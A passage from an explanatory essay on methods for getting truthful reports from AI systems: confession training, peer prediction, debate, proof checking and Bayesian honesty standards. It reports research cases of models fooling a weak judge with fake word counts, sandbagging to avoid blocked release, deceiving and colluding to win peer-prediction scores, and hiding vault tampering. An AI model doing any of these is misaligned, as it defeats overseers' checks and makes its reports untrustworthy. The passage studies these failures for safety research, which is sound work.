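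The inequality can also be reversed, as with human evaluators who make predictable mistakes. If a model has hidden a theft so well that the judge cannot confirm a true confession and accepts denials more often, the model gets more reward for lying. Confession training therefore depends on the judge's verdicts and on the hope that honesty learned where the judge can verify it will carry over to cases where the judge cannot.

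One experiment gives some support for the method. A model had to write sentences of set lengths, and a weak judge that was bad at counting graded both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. The judge got worse at detecting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%. However, word counts are easy to check, so the experiment does not show what would happen with misconduct that no one can verify.

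On other tests, training generally made models more likely to admit that bad behaviour had caused them to miss an objective. The rate fell on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to avoid some consequence. In most of the failed confessions on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to stay below a score that would block its release. Barak and colleagues also found that models were less likely to confess when they had misunderstood the task than when they had misbehaved intentionally. They warn that a model may answer the whole questionnaire honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about.

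Developers can instead take training labels from reruns. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), models learned to explain whether hints affected their answers. The labels stayed fixed as further training changed the model's behaviour, yet its explanations matched its new behaviour better than the original behaviour that the labels described. The same pattern appeared in four more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. This is encouraging evidence that models can learn more than a fixed set of explanations. Labels from reruns are also firmer than a judge's opinion, but they exist only for influences that developers know about and can remove.

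### Reports of experience

Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed in 2023 that self-reports might eventually help show whether AI systems have experiences or desires that matter morally. They accepted that the reports of existing language models were unreliable, because the models learn from text in which people describe their feelings. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the same point about introspective reports in general. Perez and Long suggested training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, while avoiding training that rewards any particular answer about experience. If this taught the models to introspect, the ability might extend to questions whose answers nobody knows.

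The final step has no accepted ground truth. Researchers can confirm that a model would choose option B or that someone injected the concept of bread, but they have no case in which everyone agrees that an AI system was suffering. Theories of consciousness disagree about which physical or computational states involve experience, so even a complete record of a model's computation would not show whether it was suffering unless we first chose a theory. When we judge what other people feel, we rely on their resemblance to us in body and behaviour, which gives much less guidance about a language model.

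Perez and Long proposed indirect checks, such as whether reports stay the same across contexts and between similar models, and whether a model's internals support them. These checks can expose bad evidence. If a report of pain disappears when someone rewords the question, it probably reflects the wording more than the model. Lederman and Mahowald found that, under one injection setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Its reports about its experiences under the same conditions are therefore unreliable.

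Stable reports would be harder to dismiss, but a model could learn to give the same false answer everywhere. Evidence from the model's internals could show that a report depends on a particular state and not on imitation of human text, but it would not settle whether the model feels that state. The same applies to denials, because developers can train a model to deny having experiences as easily as to claim them.

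## Can truthful reporting be defined without recorded outcomes?

Some guarantees about algorithms do not depend on recorded outcomes. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person. Two datasets $D$ and $D'$ are neighbours if they differ only in one person's record. A randomised algorithm $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

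$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Suppose a survey app asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. It sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Changing a person's answer changes the probability of either message by at most a factor of three, so the app satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1. We can prove this from the algorithm alone, without knowing whether anyone has taken drugs.

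Truthfulness also depends on the world. A program that always reports that the diamond is in the vault is truthful only if the diamond is there, but its outputs are the same either way. Honesty depends on what the system believes, which its outputs do not determine either.

Researchers have therefore looked for other things to compare reports with, such as other people's reports, an argument that a judge can check, or the conclusion that ideal reasoning would draw from the evidence. Another proposal is to train a system under flawed evaluators and then describe a better evaluator to it.

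### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, looked for a way to get honest reviews of products whose quality nobody can verify. In their example, half of all products are good, and customers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones.

Suppose Ann has a bad experience. There is still a 54% chance that Ben, the next customer, will have a good one. If the website paid Ann for agreeing with Ben, she would do better to claim that her experience was good.

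Peer prediction avoids this by turning Ann's report into a forecast of Ben's. If she reports a bad experience, the website forecasts a 54% chance that Ben will report a good one. If she reports a good experience, the forecast is 71%. Ann's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to Ben's actual report. This is a proper scoring rule, with Ben's report in place of an outcome. Her expected scores are

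$$\begin{aligned}\text{honest report: }&0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46\approx-0.69,\\ \text{false report: }&0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29\approx-0.75.\end{aligned}$$

Ann therefore does better by being honest if Ben is honest too. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only their own report. The difference of 0.06 is small, but the website can multiply all the payments until the difference outweighs effort or a bribe.

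This guarantee covers only whether customers report their experiences honestly, so their reports can still be wrong about the product. If a fault appears only after five years, every early customer can honestly report that the product works. The guarantee also requires that the website know how common each experience is with each kind of product, and that customers agree with its figures.

Extra information about other reviewers can also undermine the incentive to report truthfully. Miller and colleagues cite Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which an employee has one clue about whether a plan is good and another about whether the boss will like it. No scoring rule based on the boss's opinion can extract only the first clue, so the employee shifts the report towards what the boss is likely to think. A human simulator is an extreme case, because it reports only what the evaluator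 will conclude.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed the need for the organiser to know these probabilities. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how many others will give each answer. An answer $k$ earns the information score

$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k},$$

where $\bar x_k$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric average of the shares they predicted. The score is high for answers that are more common than people expected. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

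With the same products and a very large number of customers, those who have a good experience predict that 71% of the others will report one, and those who have a bad experience predict 54%. If the product is bad, 55% report a bad experience, but the average prediction was only about 37.5%. Each report of a bad experience then scores 0.38, and each report of a good one scores −0.30. If the product is good, each report of a bad experience scores −0.73, and each report of a good one scores 0.22.

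After a bad experience, Ann thinks there is a 79% chance that the product is bad. Her expected score is therefore 0.15 if she reports a bad experience and −0.19 if she claims a good one. She does better by being honest even though she expects most people to disagree with her.

The method still assumes that respondents have the same prior probabilities and that the others answer honestly. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) adds that the method's guarantee requires infinitely many respondents.

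### Agreement without information

Peer prediction has other equilibria besides honest reporting. Suppose all customers report a good experience whatever happened to them. Ann then scores $\ln 0.71\approx-0.34$ for reporting a good experience and $\ln 0.54\approx-0.62$ for reporting a bad one, so she has no reason to change. Everyone also scores better than under honest reporting, which averages −0.63.

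The website can remove this collective gain by making customers pay for one another's scores, so that the payments add up to zero. But customers then earn as much by always reporting a good experience as by reporting honestly, and they can do so without trying the product.

Kong and colleagues present a method that rewards honest reporting strictly more than any other equilibrium when there are only two possible signals. The method requires one signal to be more common than the other. If both are equally common, comparing pairs of reports cannot distinguish an honest group from one in which everyone swaps "good" and "bad".

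Another difficulty arises when people have more than one thing they could report. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, discuss students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay's quality takes effort, but seeing its length is easy. If all the students grade by length, their grades will agree. Here too, different behavior can produce the same records, so a method that uses only the grades cannot tell whether the students graded by quality or length. Gao and colleagues prove that, without prior knowledge of how these two signals are distributed, no such method can guarantee that every student is rewarded at least as well for honestly reporting quality as in any other equilibrium.

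Evidence on whether people report truthfully is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite several studies in which participants did and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Kong and colleagues say participants in that study were honest more often with a flat payment than with peer-prediction payments. However, the task took almost no effort, and nobody had told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

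A few trusted checks can solve the problem. A teaching assistant could grade a random sample of the essays, and students would earn a reward for matching those grades and a flat payment for each unchecked essay. Suppose the reward is $10, the assistant checks one essay in ten, and careful students match the assistant's grade 80% of the time while careless students match it 50% of the time. Careful grading then earns an extra $0.1\times10\times0.3=0.30$ dollars per essay, whatever the other students do. Gao and colleagues show that this scheme needs fewer checks than combining checks with any of the applicable peer-prediction methods that they knew of. But it again requires recorded ground truth for a random sample, which biopsies provided for the scans.

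### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer $A_t$ is before and after reading another's answer $A_s$. The model that wrote $A_s$ earns

$$\log\Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log\Pr(A_t).$$

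For example, if the expert's probability for $A_t$ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is $\ln 2.5\approx0.92$. The expert does not need the correct answers, and it may be much weaker than the models it scores.

In their main experiment, the researchers made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less accurate by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. To reverse the damage, they had four copies of the original model answer questions, with one instructed to deceive, and used an expert model with only 135 million parameters to score the answers. Training the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than training it on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters that assessed the answers directly.

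Qiu and colleagues also found that weaker experts were often better at telling honest models from deceptive ones. They suggest that an expert that cannot solve a problem itself depends more on the answer it reads, so a deceptive answer harms its prediction more.

These results vary between settings. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters, but −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A judge with 7 billion parameters achieved 0.24. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers, so the method relies on ground truth to choose the expert, though not to compute the scores.

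Their theorem guarantees that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, if all the models share prior probabilities. A second theorem allows the priors to differ, but requires many models and experts drawn from the same population. Neither theorem rules out another equilibrium with an equal reward. For example, if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the experts expected this, each answer would predict the others as well as before.

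The theorems also do not cover collusion. In one test with four models, deception earned higher scores than honesty once two of the four deceived. With a smaller expert, honesty still scored higher when two deceived, and the results were mixed when three did. Copies of one AI system might easily deceive in the same way or may share honest mistakes, and either could make them agree on a false answer.

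### Proof checking

Mathematicians can sometimes establish a claim without observing anything. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Computers have found trillions of zeros on the line, but there are infinitely many, so these calculations cannot rule out an exception further along.

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof found with the company's AI system Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), outside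 mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes his computer checks, which confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version.

A proof checker starts from a short list of axioms and rules. For each line of a proof, it tests whether the rules allow that line to be derived from the axioms and earlier lines. If every line passes and the last is the Riemann hypothesis, the hypothesis follows from the axioms. Checking a step is a routine calculation, even when finding it took great ingenuity.

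Checking the proof does not require trusting whoever wrote it. Even a deceptive system could not get a false theorem accepted unless the axioms or the checking software contained an error. People must still confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but for this they need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof.

A proof shows that a statement is true, but not that the system is honest, since the system need not believe the theorem. A proof also covers only what follows from its premises. Engineers can prove that a bridge will hold if its steel has a certain strength, but they have to test the steel. A proof that the diamond is in the vault would likewise need a premise about what happened there, and the owners of the SmartVault cannot check that premise.

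### Debate

Most claims have no formal proof. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems could instead debate a question in front of a human judge. Each system receives a reward for winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one.

A debate can reduce a question too large for the judge to one small enough to check. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of a ledger with about a million transactions. The system that defends the wrong total must state a subtotal for each half. If the two subtotals add up to the wrong total, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent can point to it. After twenty halvings, the systems disagree about a single transaction, which the judge can look up.

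Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in theory, debate with ideal play on both sides would let a judge with limited computing power decide every problem in PSPACE. This class is widely believed to be much larger than the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues gave some practical support. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while debaters could quote from the text and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time and language-model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help from debaters. The program gave judges a limited but reliable way to check the debaters' quotations against the story, which kept debaters from passing off an invented passage as decisive evidence.

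The earlier steps in the ledger also depend on the last one. If the disputed transaction has no receipt, the judge has to guess which system is right. In the SmartVault, two systems might narrow their disagreement to whether a property of certain transistors could let someone fake the footage. If the judge cannot settle that question, the more persuasive system may win.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a further problem in 2020. A dishonest debater might present an argument with a thousand steps and exactly one false step that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but has only a 0.1% chance of picking the false step at random. A judge who sees no error may accept the argument. Later protocols reduce the computation the honest debater needs, but they still rely on breaking the question into steps that somebody can judge.

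### A Bayesian posterior as the standard

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define honesty by comparing reports with the conclusions of ideal reasoning. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI predictor, starts with a prior $P_0$, which gives a probability to each possible causal model of the world. Updating on a fixed dataset $D_n$ with $n$ records gives the posterior

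$$P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n).$$

The trained predictor $Q$ answers each question with a probability, and it is honest to the extent that its answers are close to those of $P_n$. The definition used so far instead compares a report with the speaker's own beliefs. An honest answer in the new sense can still be false if the prior is bad or the data are insufficient. But the posterior has no separate reporting strategy that could be rewarded for telling people what they want to hear.

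The training data must distinguish facts from what people say. If the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the society made this claim in a particular year. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act. Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

For every recorded claim, training must also include a latent variable for whether the claim is true. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables like this one as explanations, and the predictor gives them probabilities. A user can then ask "Is the Earth accelerating upwards?" instead of "What would the Flat Earth Society say?", and the two answers can differ.

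An invented example shows how this works and what it assumes. Two independent sources claim that a drug is safe. The prior gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. Suppose such sources would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The posterior probability that the drug is safe is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.3^2}\approx0.88,$$

and the chance that a third source will make the same claim is about 0.74.

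Under the reverse assumption, sources call a drug safe 30% of the time when it is safe and 80% when it is not. The posterior probability of safety falls to 0.12, but the chance that a third source will call the drug safe is still 0.74. The two priors predict the same statements by sources but lead to opposite conclusions about the drug, so a dataset of only such statements could not distinguish between them.

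Bengio and colleagues expect richer data to exclude the reversed reading. For instance, direct measurements could show that similar sources are usually right about other drugs. Beyond such cases, they rely on two assumptions about how the predictor will represent the world:

- Factual latent dominance (Assumption 4.10): with enough data, the causal models favoured by the posterior typically give facts about the world a central role in explaining what people say.
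- Adequate natural language semantics (Assumption 4.11): with enough data and computation, the predictor does not confidently rule out the intended meaning of a question unless the data justify it.

The argument for factual latent dominance is that one fact can explain many statements. If a chemical compound has some property, that property helps explain papers about the compound by different authors in different languages. A model that treated each statement separately would have to be more complicated. Bengio and colleagues support the assumption about language by pointing to the abilities of existing language models and to the pressure on a statement to keep a consistent meaning across paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

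Both arguments are plausible for facts that people usually get right. They are weaker where people share a mistake, because a common belief can also explain many statements at once. In the SmartVault, "people think the diamond is there" predicts what people say better than "the diamond is there" does. Even if developers require a variable labeled "the diamond is there", it may still represent what people think. Bengio and colleagues say that developers need to test both assumptions, and suggest comparing answers to factual questions with answers about what people would say. Such tests could expose a predictor that confuses the two on familiar topics, but if a theft were hidden, developers would again have no known answer to check against.

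### Statements nobody can observe

The guarantees also depend on the kind of statement. If the observed data settle whether a statement is true, Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor with enough data and computation will approach the right answer. For unobservable statements, such as claims about someone's intentions, they offer only a weaker guarantee (Claim 4.18), which concerns whether the posterior probability lies in some interval rather than whether the statement is true.

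Let $\delta$ be a bound on the gap between $Q$ and $P_n$ that holds with high probability. Then, with the same probability,

$$Q(y\mid x)\in(\ell+\delta,\;h-\delta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad P_n(y\mid x)\in(\ell,h).$$

Here $y$ is the statement, $x$ is the context, and $\ell$ and $h$ are the ends of the interval. If $\delta$ is 0.02 and the predictor gives a 7% chance that an agent intends to deceive, the posterior probability lies between 5% and 9%, so the agent may still intend to deceive.

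This definition can establish little in the hospital example, where two possible scanners fitted the same results but implied that 75% or 50% of people with positive scans were ill. If the prior gives the scanners equal weight, the posterior probability that a person with a positive scan is ill is 62.5%. Adding more scans doesn't change this, because the results are equally likely with either scanner. A predictor that answers 62.5% is therefore honest by this definition, even though that rate is wrong for both scanners.

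Like differential privacy, closeness to a posterior can in principle be defined without reference to the actual world, because the prior and the data determine $P_n$. But nobody can calculate $P_n$ for a realistic range of possible worlds, so nobody can measure $\delta$ directly. Bengio and colleagues assume that the predictor converges to the posterior and leave measuring the remaining error to future work. They also specify what the system for labelling facts and communication acts must do, but do not yet give an algorithm for it.

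They acknowledge that their design does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer makes the predictor's reasoning explicit only where that reasoning can be put into words. Internal representations that never reach the Explainer could contain beliefs that no available statement expresses.

The safety argument from Bengio and colleagues is meant to work without a full solution. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Training never rewards predictions for their effects on the world, so it gives such a predictor no direct advantage. They prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. The second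 is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor were 100, the probability would be at most one in ten million. The proof does not supply these values, and the argument that both are small is partly informal. Even if the safety argument succeeds, it limits the risk of serious harm but does not guarantee that any particular report is true.

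### Describing a better evaluator

Evaluation-Conditioned Training replaces the missing outcome with a description of a better evaluator. Harris and colleagues tested it on addition problems and, in a second experiment, on political bias. For the second experiment, they generated 3,240 pairs of prompts on political topics, with answers written from two progressive and two conservative perspectives. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these answers and stated in each prompt which perspective the evaluator held. None of the training labels was neutral. They then told the model that its evaluator was unbiased and gave it 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair asking for opposite sides of an issue.

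| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Trained with correct descriptions | 64.8% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 49.4% |
| Trained without descriptions | 49.8% |
| No additional training | 82.0% |

The shuffled descriptions show that the benefit came from matching each answer to the right evaluator, not just from adding text to the prompt. But the model was most even-handed before any of this training, and correct descriptions prevented a little less than half of the damage from the biased answers. The grader was another language model, from the same family as the one that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence of the effect's direction, not its precise size.

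In the addition experiment, the method raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%. However, the researchers selected versions of the model during training partly by testing them with an evaluator less easily swayed than any in the training data. This test required knowing the correct sums, so developers who needed the method for hidden facts could not use an equivalent one.

Extrapolating to a better evaluator requires accurate descriptions in training. Harris and colleagues argue that explaining how feedback goes wrong is easier than giving perfect feedback. The model must also treat the description of an ideal evaluator as true, but it might instead infer that its real evaluators are the same people as before and answer accordingly. Harris and colleagues think the description will have at least some influence, but they are unsure how serious this problem is.

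Suppose developers of the SmartVault train a reporter with evaluators described as noticing 50%, 70% or 90% of tampering. The reporter could learn to state what someone would conclude if they noticed that share of *all* tampering, or that share of the tampering *humans can understand*. If humans can understand all the tampering in the training cases, both rules fit every label. If the developers then describe an evaluator who notices 100%, a reporter following the first rule would reveal an attack that no human understands, while one following the second would say that the diamond is safe.
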